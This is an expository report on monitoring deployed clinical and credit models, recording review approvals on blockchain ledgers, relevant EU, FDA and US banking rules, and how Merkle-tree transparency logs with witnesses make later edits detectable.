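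Variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). For the COPD review:

- Q₁ = 0.72 / 1.28 = 0.5625, Q₂ = 1.0368 / 1.72 = 0.6028 and A² = 0.5184.
- The three terms in the square brackets are 0.20, 59 × 0.0441 = 2.60 and 539 × 0.0844 = 45.49, which add up to 48.29.
- Dividing by 60 × 540 = 32,400 gives a variance of 0.00149. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.0386.

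The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.64 to 0.80. It contains the claimed 0.78, so the model may not have changed, but it also contains 0.65, which would be a serious decline. The table shows the interval for other numbers of patients, assuming that 10% have a flare-up and the observed AUROC is still 0.72.

| Patients | Flare-ups | Standard error | 95% interval |
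|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15 | 0.077 | 0.57 to 0.87 |
| 300 | 30 | 0.055 | 0.61 to 0.83 |
| 600 | 60 | 0.039 | 0.64 to 0.80 |
| 1,200 | 120 | 0.027 | 0.67 to 0.77 |
| 2,400 | 240 | 0.019 | 0.68 to 0.76 |

The hospital would need roughly 1,000 patients before an observed value of 0.72 ruled out a true value of 0.78. In the lung study, the researchers expected an interval of 0.66 to 0.84, which they considered narrow enough for a first estimate of how useful a blood marker was. An interval that wide is much less useful for detecting a drop of 0.06.

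The true intervals may be even wider. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, a review that used the same formula, warns that the formula can understate uncertainty when one outcome is much rarer than the other or when the same patient contributes several observations. Both conditions could apply to a hospital that scores the same COPD patients at every visit.

By the same arithmetic, if the true AUROC were still 0.78, the measured AUROC in a quarter with 600 patients would fall below 0.72 by chance about 5% of the time. If the true value had dropped to 0.70, the rule would miss the drop about 30% of the time. The card also calls for the AUROC in each subgroup but doesn't make clear whether the threshold applies there. If it applied separately to men and women, with 300 of each, a model with a true AUROC of 0.78 in both groups would trigger a new validation in about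 23% of quarters.

The other trigger, a prevalence shift of more than 10%, could be relative or absolute. If the usual flare-up rate is 10%, a relative shift of more than 10% means a rate above 11% or below 9%. With 600 patients, this would happen by chance in nearly four quarters out of ten. An absolute shift of more than ten percentage points means a rate above 20%, so a rise from 10% to 19% would not set off the trigger. The developer needs to say which it means before the first report, or the hospital could choose the more convenient reading afterwards.

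The 0.72 threshold could still be useful if the hospital treated a single low figure as a reason to look more closely, and pooled several quarters before concluding that the model had declined. But pooling takes time, and meanwhile patients would be exposed to a model that might really be worse. A report that gave the number of flare-ups and the interval beside each AUROC would at least let readers see how uncertain a single quarter's figure is.

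### Late outcomes and changed outcomes

Because the COPD predictor looks twelve months ahead, the hospital cannot fully score predictions from January to March 2026 until the end of March 2027. By then the hospital may have replaced version 1.0.0 with version 2.0.0, and the report would describe a model no longer in use. A report therefore needs to state the dates of the predictions, the dates of the outcomes, and the model version that made the predictions.

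The hospital's records may miss flare-ups treated by a family doctor or another hospital. If 10 of the 60 flare-ups went unrecorded in this way, the apparent rate would fall from 10% to 8.3%. This 17% relative drop would be enough to trigger a new validation even though nothing had changed among the patients.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that outcome data are often delayed, expensive or unavailable. It proposes treating monitoring as a set of statistical tests that compare data from before and after deployment, with separate tests for changes in the data and for a decline in performance. A hospital could test for changes in the data every month and for a decline in performance when the outcomes arrive.

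A harder problem arises when the model works and clinicians act on it. In the earlier example with five patients, the two who had flare-ups had predicted risks of 60% and 30%, the other three had risks of 50%, 20% and 10%, and the AUROC was 0.83. Suppose a doctor sees the 60% prediction, changes that patient's treatment and prevents the flare-up. Now only the patient at 30% has a flare-up. The model ranks that patient above just two of the other four, so the AUROC falls to 0.50, the same as guessing, even though the predictions haven't changed and the treated patient is better off.

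*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) analyses this problem mathematically. Leaving out the treated patients does not solve it, because untreated patients usually differ from treated ones. If a hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 40%, the remaining patients all have low predicted risks, and nobody can tell from their results whether the model separates high risks from low ones. Statisticians can sometimes correct for this by giving some patients more weight, but only if chance played some part in who received treatment.

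A randomised trial avoids the bias because its untreated group is a fair sample of all patients. But trials are expensive, and a hospital may be unwilling to withhold a treatment that works. Chen and colleagues therefore use the data from treated patients too. They show that averaging the AUROCs of the treated and untreated groups can favour the worse of two models. Their method instead reweights the treated patients to resemble those who would or would not have had the event without treatment. In tests on synthetic and real data, it picked the better model more reliably than evaluation on the untreated group alone. The method still needs a randomised trial, which few monitoring programmes have.

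A model can also change the data it receives. In Bern, doctors ordered a blood test within four hours of 74% of BEACON's alarms, but in only 60% of comparison periods without an alarm. BEACON's predictions depend partly on how recent such tests are. Noori and colleagues don't conclude that the alarms caused the extra tests, because a doctor may have noticed the same deterioration without the alarm.

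### Feedback from users

Clinicians' ratings arrive much sooner than outcomes. Over 13 weeks at the Montreal Heart Institute, PACS-AI collected 638 ratings covering 14.9% of its models' reports, and 78.1% of the ratings were positive. Kadoury and colleagues warn against treating that percentage as a measure of accuracy, because clinicians more often review cases that the system has flagged or where they disagree with it.

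If each rated report had one rating, clinicians approved about 12% of all reports, rejected about 3% and left 85% unrated. The approval rate for all reports could then be anything from 12% to 97%. Having clinicians rate every report in a random sample of a few hundred would give a much better estimate than a larger number of volunteered ratings.

The ratings also combine different complaints. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 were about a missed finding that mattered clinically and 14 were about slow results. A positive rating shows only that the clinician agreed with the model, and both may have been wrong. The negative ratings are still useful as leads, because the hospital can investigate the 41 possible missed findings without knowing how common missed findings are overall.

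### Alert thresholds on the ledger

FICO's *More Than an Audit Trail* describes a way to stop people from changing the thresholds later. While building a model, FICO's data scientists decide what to monitor and which results should raise an alert, and they store these rules on the blockchain that holds the model's development record. When a customer deploys the model, the monitoring software reads the rules from that blockchain. FICO does not release a model without these rules.

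The measures concern *latent features*, the intermediate quantities that a model computes from its inputs to produce a score. In FICO's example, two latent features should be active together in 1% of cases within a rolling hour. If the figure falls below 0.5% or rises above 1.2%, the software alerts human operators, who might adjust how they use the score or switch to a simpler model.

For the COPD predictor, a ledger entry recording the 0.72 threshold would prevent the hospital from lowering it to 0.68 after a bad quarter and claiming it had always been 0.68. But the entry doesn't make the threshold a good one. If FICO's example model handled 1,000 independent cases an hour, chance alone would push the monitored figure above 1.2% in about one hour out of five, compared with about 2% of hours at 10,000 cases an hour. FICO's article doesn't report how many alerts the method produces or how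 many of them revealed a real problem.

The ledger also can't show that anyone ran the monitoring software or fed it the right data. The hospital would need to file the results as well, with the model version and the number of cases, so an auditor could compare them with the rule.

### General-purpose chat models

A chat model has no single outcome like a flare-up. People use the same model to write software, draft letters and ask about symptoms, and the company usually doesn't find out whether an answer was right. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya describe what companies can report instead: how people use the model, which incidents and rule violations occurred, what feedback users gave, and indicators of wider effects such as energy use. They found that companies collect some of this information but generally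 don't share it, even in summary form. For example, companies that control access to their models look for abuse but seldom publish what they find.

Their early example of good practice is Anthropic's Economic Index, which since February 2025 has reported what kinds of work people use Claude models for. This is useful to economists, and a bank could use it to learn whether customers use a model for financial questions, but it does not show how often the answers were wrong. Developers of models that anyone can download know even less, because other people run the models on their own computers.

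An organisation that uses a language model for one task can measure more. A hospital in San Diego used one to answer questions from patients' records for a report on the quality of sepsis care. It ran the same questions several times, and on average 95.4% of pairs of answers agreed. Agreement was almost perfect on whether a patient had refused treatment, but fell to 86.4% on whether there had been an infection, which requires more interpretation. Agreement is easy to measure because nobody has to know the right answers, but for the same reason it can't reveal when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

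### Monitoring and incident-reporting duties

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and review experience from its use to identify when the system needs correcting. The provider must base this monitoring on a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template for the plan. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Under the version adopted in 2024, they have up to 15 days in most cases and less after a death.

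The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed dates in the AI Act, and cites late technical standards as one reason for changing the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

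But Digital Policy Alert, in *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, reports that Articles 72 and 73 have applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in one group of regulated products, which included medical devices when the Act was adopted. On that reading, a company selling a real version of the COPD predictor as a high-risk medical device would already have to monitor it and report serious incidents, a year before the official template was due and two years before the main requirements for its product applied.

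In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Lohachab and colleagues note that the FDA's guidance covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device and includes the *predetermined change control plan*. In this plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to the model and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. A monitoring report could then provide evidence that a planned change was due, if the plan had specified what would trigger it.

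Separate federal rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices, normally within 30 days of learning of them. These rules work better for devices that break than for models that slowly get worse. If the COPD predictor's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70, more high-risk patients would receive low scores, but a doctor treating one of them for a flare-up might have no reason to suspect the model.

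## How reviews and approvals are recorded

An *approval* is an entry showing that an account in a named role, using a named key, moved a specific document from one *lifecycle state* to another at a stated time. The lifecycle state is the stage the document has reached, such as submitted, validated, published or withdrawn. An approval can look the same whether the reviewer spent a week on the document or never opened it.

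### What an approval means

An account with the role of publisher used its secret key to move the COPD card, a file whose hash begins with 43a94e0c, from "validated" to "published", and the blockchain recorded the time. The hash identifies the approved draft, so the developer can't later claim that the approval applied to a different one. The time shows whether the approval came before or after any harm the model caused a patient, and the role distinguishes a reviewer's approval from a developer's approval of its own card.

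Writing "Approved" on a card achieves much less. PyPI's *SMART Model Card*, the download page for the software that creates these cards, shows how to attach the note "Approved" under the name "Dr. Smith". The user types both the note and the name, so the note doesn't prove that Dr. Smith wrote it. Adding the note also doesn't change the card's state on the ledger.

The FDA has stricter rules for signatures on the electronic records that its regulations require. *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997) requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. Each signature must belong to one individual, whose identity the organisation must check beforehand. SMART links accounts to organisations, so a hospital with a question about a review might know which organisation to contact but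 not which person.

An approval also differs from a certification. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-sharing project, reproduces the international definition of an attestation as a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. Gaia-X's *Certification* defines certification as an attestation by a third party. The approval of the COPD card would therefore count as certification only if an independent reviewer had checked the card against stated requirements. Even then, the statement would not by itself give a hospital a legal guarantee.

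An approval also does not establish that the card is true. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard behind these definitions, defines *verification* as confirming that claims about past events or results are true, and *validation* as confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible. Both require objective evidence. On the COPD card, the AUROC of 0.78 is a past result that someone could verify by running the test again. The claim that the model is suitable for outpatients at another hospital would need validation. SMART's "validated" state guarantees neither, because a reviewer can grant it without supplying evidence.

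### SMART's roles and states

SMART has three main roles. The developer writes and submits the card, the reviewer judges it, and the publisher releases and can later withdraw it. The smart contracts reject any action from an account that lacks the right role. The table shows how a card moves between states.

| State | Who acts next | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Created | Developer | Submits the card for review |
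| Submitted | Reviewer | Validates it, rejects it or requests changes |
| Changes requested | Developer | Revises the card and submits it again |
| Validated | Publisher | Publishes it |
| Published | Publisher | Withdraws it |
| Rejected | Nobody | Final |
| Withdrawn | Nobody | Final |

A developer can revise a card up to ten times within the same record. In one test, a reviewer requested changes to card number 626 and the developer filed revision 1. Each revision raises the last part of the version number, for example from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1. Larger changes, such as a new algorithm or new validation data, require a new record with its own review.

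Lohachab and colleagues ran 748 successful transactions on a public test network, and each account performed only its own role's actions. Reviewers validated 137 cards, requested changes 54 times and rejected 43 cards. These were test scenarios, so the numbers don't indicate how strict real reviewers would be.

Rejection is final so that a failed card can't return to the process and bypass review. The developer has to start a new record, and the old one remains as evidence of the failure. But Lohachab and colleagues don't describe any link from a rejected card to its replacement. A developer could submit nearly the same card again, hope for a more lenient reviewer and show customers only the second record. A hospital would need to search the developer's other records to find the rejection.

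Withdrawal is final for a similar reason. If publishers could restore an old card, they could put it back into use without a new review, even if treatment or the patients had since changed. But nobody can undo a mistaken withdrawal, so the developer would have to file the same card as a new record and wait for another review.

### The COPD card's history

SMART gives each record a numbered token, which its creator cannot transfer to anyone else. Version 1.0.0 of the COPD card is token 641, and version 2.0.0 is token 642. Their histories are as follows:

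| Token | Action | Role | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 641 | Files version 1.0.0, with the hash beginning 43a94e0c | Developer | Created |
| 641 | Submits the card | Developer | Submitted |
| 641 | Approves the card | Reviewer | Validated |
| 641 | Releases the card | Publisher | Published |
| 641 | Withdraws the card | Publisher | Withdrawn |
| 642 | Files version 2.0.0 as the successor to 641 | Developer | Created |
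| 642 | Submits the card | Developer | Submitted |
| 642 | Approves the card | Reviewer | Validated |
| 642 | Releases the card | Publisher | Published |

The first entry, number 1379 on the ledger, contains the hash and the action "Create". The matching event records the developer's account, which belongs to "alice.org", and the address of the stored file. When the developer filed version 2.0.0, the contract recorded that token 642 supersedes token 641, so a reader who starts from the new card can find the old one.

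The reviewer must have accepted the card as first submitted, because a revision would have changed its version number to 1.0.1.

Each entry contains the old and new states, the account responsible, the content hash and any identity information, but the fields Lohachab and colleagues list don't include a written reason for the change. They withdrew the card to test the link between versions, but a hospital that saw only the change of state might suspect a dangerous fault. Adding a reason would help, because a hospital needs to respond differently to a safety problem than to a routine update.

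On SMART's platform, the publisher has to withdraw the old card before the developer can create its linked successor, so neither version has a published card until the publisher releases version 2.0.0. If a hospital kept using the old model during those days or weeks, its doctors would be relying on a model whose only card had been withdrawn.

### FICO's approval chain

FICO's design, described in the patent application by Zoldi and Rahman, records approvals for the parts of a model as well as for the finished model. Each requirement, data source, variable and piece of code can have one or more required approvers. For example, one requirement might be that a fraud model improve its detection rate by 30% at a fixed ratio of false alarms to real frauds. If someone edits an approved requirement, it loses its approval.

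The finished model then needs approvals from different parts of the organisation. The project owner marks it "ready for deployment", and a manager from a separate governance team changes this to "deploy". If the model needs outside approval, a regulator marks it "certified". Only then can staff put it into use, and they mark it "decommissioned" when they retire it. The "certified" status may not count as certification under the ISO/IEC standard, which requires a third party with no user interest, because the standard lists regulators who protect consumers among the organisations that represent users.

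Each log entry gives the person, the action, the time, any notes and, in some versions, the old and new values. Staff can look up every variable approved by a director, or the approval status of every variable in a model. FICO suggests that an outside auditor could use such records to report that reviewers had approved all the variables, and name them. This would be much more informative than a single approval of the whole model. If a variable turned out to discriminate against some borrowers, the bank could find who had approved it and which other models used it.

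But some of these detailed approvals may be automatic. FICO's developers work in *sprints*, blocks of work with a start and end date. When a manager approves a completed sprint, the system also approves any requirements in it not yet approved. An auditor who looked up one of those requirements would find an approver and a time, although the manager may never have considered it separately. The log would need to distinguish individual approvals from automatic ones.

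FICO's ledger is also private. The patent application suggests giving a regulator access to models, variables and code but not to the requirements, so the regulator could see that the governance team had approved a fraud model, but not what the model was supposed to achieve. SMART's entries, by contrast, are public.

The two designs also treat failed and outdated models differently. A rejection in FICO's system sends the work back to the scientists instead of closing the record. Staff can retire a model, name its successor and deploy that successor in a single transaction. If the deployment fails, the system cancels the retirement too. This avoids the gap that SMART leaves between a card and its successor.

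### Filing a monitoring report

In SMART, monitoring reports appear only as later records in the audit trail. Lohachab and colleagues do not specify how to monitor a model and act on the results, so the following extension is an invented example.

Suppose a hospital has filed a monitoring plan with the card's threshold of 0.72 for the AUROC. The plan also states that the hospital's safety committee must decide what to do within two weeks if a result falls below it. The hospital scores 600 patients with version 1.0.0 from January to March 2026 and waits until the end of March 2027 for the outcomes. The ledger might then show these entries:

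| Date in 2027 | Account | Entry | State of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | Hospital | Files a report with 60 flare-ups and an AUROC of 0.71 | Submitted |
| 19 April | Reviewer | Asks how many patients have no recorded outcome | Changes requested |
| 26 April | Hospital | Adds the number and files the report again | Submitted |
| 3 May | Reviewer | Confirms that the calculation follows the plan | Accepted |
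| 3 May | Smart contract | Records that 0.71 is below 0.72 and sets a deadline of 17 May | Decision due |
| 15 May | Safety committee | Records its decision and reasons | Closed |

The reviewer accepts the report because the calculation is correct, even though the result is bad for the model. The report and the model should therefore have separate statuses. Otherwise a hospital might take "approved" to mean the model did well, or a reviewer might reject an accurate report because its findings were unwelcome. In ISO/IEC's terms, the reviewer is verifying a past result.

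The committee could decide to keep using the model. With 60 flare-ups among 600 patients, the 95% interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.79, so the model may be no worse than the 0.78 on its card. The committee might record this reason, recheck the figures after the next quarter and ask doctors to look more closely at patients with low predicted risks. An outsider could then see that the committee knew about the low result and could judge its reason for keeping the model.

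It could also restrict the model, for example by excluding patients over 80 if the errors were concentrated among them. SMART doesn't allow anyone to edit a published card, so the publisher would have to withdraw the card and the developer file a successor with a narrower purpose. The hospital can apply the restriction immediately, but the ledger would contain no published description of the restricted use while the new card was under review. A separate entry announcing the restriction would fill this gap.

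Finally, the committee could stop using the model. Withdrawing the card would not switch the model off, because the ledger doesn't control the hospital's software. The committee's entry should therefore state separately what happens to the card and to the model, and the hospital should confirm when it has switched the model off. One hospital's decision to stop is also no reason to withdraw the card everywhere, since the model may work well on other hospitals' patients.

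### Effective challenge in US banks

US bank regulators use the term *effective challenge* for the kind of review that an approval should represent. The text attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate the risk and bring about appropriate changes. They need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. Three agencies replaced their guidance on managing the risks of models with this version on 17 April 2026, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

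The ledger can provide some evidence of a reviewer's independence, qualifications and influence. Identity records can show whether the reviewer works for the developer, and they could include the reviewer's qualifications. If a reviewer requests changes and the developer then files a different card, this suggests that the reviewer had some influence. A developer could stage this by leaving a few spelling mistakes for the reviewer to find, so an auditor should look at what changed. A review with no requested changes wasn't necessarily weak, because the original card may have been good.

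The guidance also warns about conflicts of interest, such as when the development and validation teams have different incentives. But it says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. This is a problem for ledgers, because it is much easier to record who reviewed a model than how well they did it. A careful review by a colleague could be more useful than a superficial one by an outside firm, but the firm's approval would look more impressive on the ledger.

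The agencies still recommend that someone inside or outside the bank validate models bought from a vendor, although the vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. A ledger entry should therefore record what the reviewer could see, because an approval based on reading the model card is much weaker than one based on testing the model on the bank's own customers.

The guidance is not binding, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It covers traditional statistical models and some AI models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. It would apply to a bank's credit-scoring model but not to its chat assistant.

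### One firm in every role

Separate roles are useful only if different people hold them. When the roles in SMART belong to different accounts, no single account can both create and approve a card, but a company could open three accounts and have one employee use them all. The ledger would still show a developer, a reviewer and a publisher, all following the rules.

Some systems deliberately let the same person write and review a card. *Model Card Lifecycle Review* describes one of these, Bailo, which is the British intelligence agency GCHQ's system for managing models. A model's owners periodically check that its card is still accurate, and they must set a date when they complete a review. This suits routine maintenance, because the owners are likely to know what has changed, but it doesn't give outsiders an independent check.

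SMART keeps a registry of *identity claims*, signed statements that link an account to an organisation for a fixed period. The ledger saves the current claim with each action, so readers can see which organisation the account represented at the time, even after the claim expires. In the trial, the developer, reviewer and publisher were the test identities alice.org, bob.org and carol.org, so the names are not evidence that three institutions examined the COPD card.

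By default, an action can go ahead without a valid claim, though an institution can require one for selected actions. A claim is only as reliable as its issuer. Two organisations with different names may have the same owner, so the issuer would need to check who controls them, and readers would need to know what the issuer had checked.

FICO separates its developers from its governance staff, but both groups normally work for the same company. The design also allows a person to develop one model and approve another. Two colleagues could therefore approve each other's work, each hoping for lenient treatment in return. An auditor could look for such pairs in the log, which records every approver's name.

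### Paid and careless reviewers

A developer may instead hire an outside reviewer. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who acts on the developer's behalf and under its control still performs a first-party assessment, the same category as an internal review. Payment does not necessarily give the developer control, but a reviewer that depends on one developer for most of its income has a reason to approve that developer's next model card. The ledger could record who chose the reviewer, who paid, and whether the fee depended on the result. The developer and reviewer could still leave out other business between them, so these disclosures work best if false statements have legal consequences.

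A reviewer can also approve a card without reading it. This is a real risk with SMART, because its software can fill in all seven sections of a card from a template with a few lines of code. The developer is supposed to replace the placeholder text. The software can check whether a card follows SMART's required format, but not whether the text describes the right model. If both the developer and the reviewer were careless, a card with another model's limitations could be published.

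The ledger's timestamps can reveal some careless reviews. If a reviewer approved a long model card 90 seconds after receiving it, an auditor would have good reason to question the approval. But a reviewer who wanted to avoid suspicion could wait a week before approving it.

Panels, in which several accounts must agree, are a more promising remedy. SMART supports them and requires their members to have valid identity claims. Lohachab and colleagues registered two extra accounts, dave.org and eve.org, to test panels, but neither account completed a transaction in the recorded runs. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how panels would work in practice.

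A panel's benefit depends on its voting rule and its members' independence. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw in a model card, independently of the others. If all three must approve, the card passes only if they all miss the flaw, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. If two approvals are enough, the probability is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%, a modest improvement on a single reviewer. If each reviewer instead has a 60% chance of missing the flaw, the card passes under the two-approval rule about 65% of the time, which is worse than with a single reviewer.

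The reviewers' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. If all three rely on the developer's summary, and it leaves out the flaw, they will probably all miss it. The panel would be more useful if each reviewer had a different task, such as checking the data, rerunning the tests or speaking to doctors.

Reviewers could also publish their reasons. In a useful note on the COPD card, the reviewer might write that they had checked the patient definition but had not rerun the AUROC test, and that the card was acceptable only for a trial that would not affect treatment. A careless reviewer could write a generic note or have a language model draft a convincing one. But an auditor can check a specific claim, such as having rerun the test on a named dataset, which makes a false approval riskier for the reviewer.

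### Emergency publication

A hospital might need to replace a failing model before a review is complete, or a developer might need to publish a new warning. SMART allows emergency publication, but only after the card reaches the validated state.

This rule prevents a publisher from skipping the reviewer, but it doesn't give the reviewer more time. Under pressure, a reviewer might approve the card after a few minutes, and the ledger would record this as an ordinary validation. A review marked as incomplete would be more informative, because readers would know to be careful.

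The US bank guidance takes this approach. Validation normally comes before a model's first use, but an urgent business need may justify using the model earlier. In that case, the agencies recommend paying more attention to the model's limitations, telling the people affected about them, and adding controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. A hospital could follow both this guidance and SMART's rule, since the guidance covers using a model and SMART's rule covers publishing its card.

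For the COPD predictor, the ledger could have a separate state for emergency use, recording who authorised it, the reason, the unfinished checks and an expiry date. FICO's design already allows approvals to expire on a set date. If the reviewer had not finished by the expiry date, the authorisation would lapse, but someone at the hospital would still have to turn the model off.

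## How a shared ledger makes later changes detectable

A ledger entry dated March is weak evidence if the operator could have written it in June. A shared ledger has one short fingerprint that depends on all its entries, so outsiders who have kept a copy of the fingerprint can detect any later change to those entries.

### Hash chains

BioFirewall's log is a *hash chain*, in which the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it. Let H be a hash function such as SHA-256, which SMART uses and whose output is 32 bytes long. For the COPD card's history, the first three fingerprints would be:

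h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

Entry 3 is the reviewer's approval of version 1.0.0. If someone changed the reviewer's name in it, h₃ and every later fingerprint would change. An auditor who had written down h₈ before the change could recompute the chain from the entries and would get a different value. Without the original h₈, the auditor would not detect the change, because an administrator could recompute the whole chain to match the altered entry.

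The method relies on nobody being able to find two different files with the same hash. Otherwise a developer could prepare two versions of a card with the same hash, one with a warning and one without, then file one and later show the other. For SHA-256, the best general method known for finding such a pair would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, a number with 39 digits.

Long chains are slow to check. To show a hospital that entry 3 belongs to a chain of a million entries, the operator would have to send h₂ and all 999,997 entries after the third.

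### A Merkle tree over eight entries

A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs until one hash is left. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines such a tree for public logs of website certificates, the files that let a browser check it has reached the right site. It adds that the same mechanism could log any kind of file.

Suppose a log held the first eight entries in the COPD card's history, up to the reviewer's approval of version 2.0.0. Entry 5 is the withdrawal of version 1.0.0, and entry 6 is the filing of version 2.0.0. The tree would look like this:

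```
                  root
              /          \
          1–4              5–8
         /   \            /   \
      1–2     3–4      5–6     7–8
      / \     / \      / \     / \
     1   2   3   4    5   6   7   8
```

Each number in the bottom row stands for the hash of one entry. The hash labelled 1–2 is the hash of 1 and 2 together, 1–4 is the hash of 1–2 and 3–4 together, and so on up to the *root*, so a change to any entry changes the root. Before hashing, the program puts a 0 in front of an entry and a 1 in front of a pair, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

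The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, which produces a *checkpoint*. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains that the signature makes misbehaviour undeniable. If someone collected two checkpoints that both gave the number of entries as eight but had different roots, the operator could not blame a network error.

### Inclusion proofs

An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose a hospital has a copy of entry 3, the approval of version 1.0.0, and wants to check it against the root. The operator sends three hashes: 4, 1–2 and 5–8. The hospital's software then does the following:

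1. It hashes entry 3.
2. It combines the result with hash 4 to get 3–4.
3. It combines 1–2 with 3–4 to get 1–4.
4. It combines 1–4 with 5–8 and compares the result with the root.

If the approval in the log named a different reviewer, the last step would fail. Each additional hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover, so twenty hashes, which take up 640 bytes, are enough for a million entries.

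The hospital must already have the entry, its position, the size of the log and a root it has reason to trust. If it downloads the root from the operator at the same time as the proof, the operator could have built a tree for that hospital alone.

An inclusion proof also doesn't show that an entry is the latest one about a model. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* points out the same limit in a server that hands out people's encryption keys. The server can give a valid proof for a key that its owner has since replaced. In the COPD log, the proof that the publisher released version 1.0.0 would still be valid after the publisher withdrew that version.

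To find the withdrawal, the hospital could search the log for the model's name, but the operator could leave out a result. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains that an ordinary log cannot prove that it has returned every matching entry. Somebody has to download every entry at least once and look through them all. Valsorda and others are working on an index that could prove its search results complete.

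### Consistency proofs

A *consistency proof* shows that an old log is the beginning of the new one, with nothing changed or removed. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had six entries, just after the developer filed version 2.0.0. That root was the hash of two other hashes, one covering entries 1–4 and the other covering entries 5–6.

When the log has eight entries, the operator sends the auditor three hashes: 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The auditor combines the first two and checks that the result matches the saved root. The auditor then combines 5–6 with 7–8 to get 5–8, combines 1–4 with 5–8, and checks the result against the new root. Both roots were computed from hashes 1–4 and 5–6, so the first six entries must be the same in both logs. If the operator had deleted the withdrawal of version 1.0.0, hash 5–6 would be different, and no set of hashes could match both roots.

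This proof needs at most 21 hashes for a log of a million entries, according to the limit that Laurie and colleagues give. The auditor also needs the old root and the number of entries it covered. A hospital that first looks at the log in July has no old root, so it can't detect a change made in June unless somebody else saved one.

### Split views

An operator can pass both inclusion and consistency checks and still deceive people by keeping two logs, which is called a *split view*. Suppose a regulator has told a developer to withdraw version 1.0.0 of a model, but the developer wants a hospital to keep paying for it. If the developer runs the log, it can show the regulator one in which entry 5 is the withdrawal, and show the hospital another in which entry 5 is a routine notice about another model. The developer only ever adds entries to each log, so every inclusion and consistency proof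 succeeds.

Laurie and colleagues concede that a split view defeats their auditing methods, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023) seem to conclude the opposite in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*. They used an automated tool to prove that two systems built on Merkle trees are secure, and state that nobody needs to trust the log's maintainer.

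Whether later changes can be detected depends on who keeps the root. One of Cheval and colleagues' two systems logs every request to decrypt someone's data. Several independent trustees store the latest root, refuse a new one without a consistency proof, and sign the stored root for anyone who asks. The system assumes that the trustees behave correctly, so it still depends on trust, but in the trustees instead of the operator.

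The hospital and the regulator could also discover the split view by exchanging checkpoints, since the two roots would differ. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for information security, includes such exchanges, known as gossip, in its survey of defences. But a hospital may not know who else reads the log, and few would bother to compare checkpoints.

### Witnesses

A *witness* is an outside service that compares checkpoints for everyone. It stores only the last checkpoint it has received from each log. For each new checkpoint, the operator sends the witness a consistency proof, and the witness adds its signature to the checkpoint if the proof is valid. Readers accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it.

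According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but detecting split views takes several. A contributor to a mailing list run by Sigsum, a project for logging signatures, explains that a witness's signature shows only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness. The operator could still show a different log to another witness.

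Requiring signatures from enough witnesses makes it harder for an operator to show different logs to different readers. If there are N witnesses and every reader requires signatures from k of them, any two sets of k signers have at least 2k − N witnesses in common. An honest witness would not sign both logs, so every witness the two sets share must be dishonest. The operator therefore needs at least one dishonest witness when readers require two of three signatures, and at least three when readers require four of five. With four of five, the log can still continue if one witness is offline.

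Valsorda's demonstration server requires signatures from two of three witnesses, and Geomys, the company that runs the server, also runs one of the witnesses. Geomys could therefore show one log to its own witness and the first outside witness, and a different log to its own witness and the second. By this count, creating a split view would take only one colluding witness, although Valsorda writes that it would take a quorum. Requiring both outside witnesses to sign would fix the problem.

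Readers also need to trust overlapping sets of witnesses. Another message on the Sigsum list describes a user and an auditor who trust entirely different witnesses. In that case, the operator could show each group a different log without anyone noticing.

An even simpler trick is to show a hospital a checkpoint from before the withdrawal. The checkpoint and the witnesses' signatures on it are real. Valsorda's original code for checking the log didn't guard against this, and he later recommended looking at the time on the signatures. His server issues a new checkpoint at least once a day, so a reader could reject any more than two days old.

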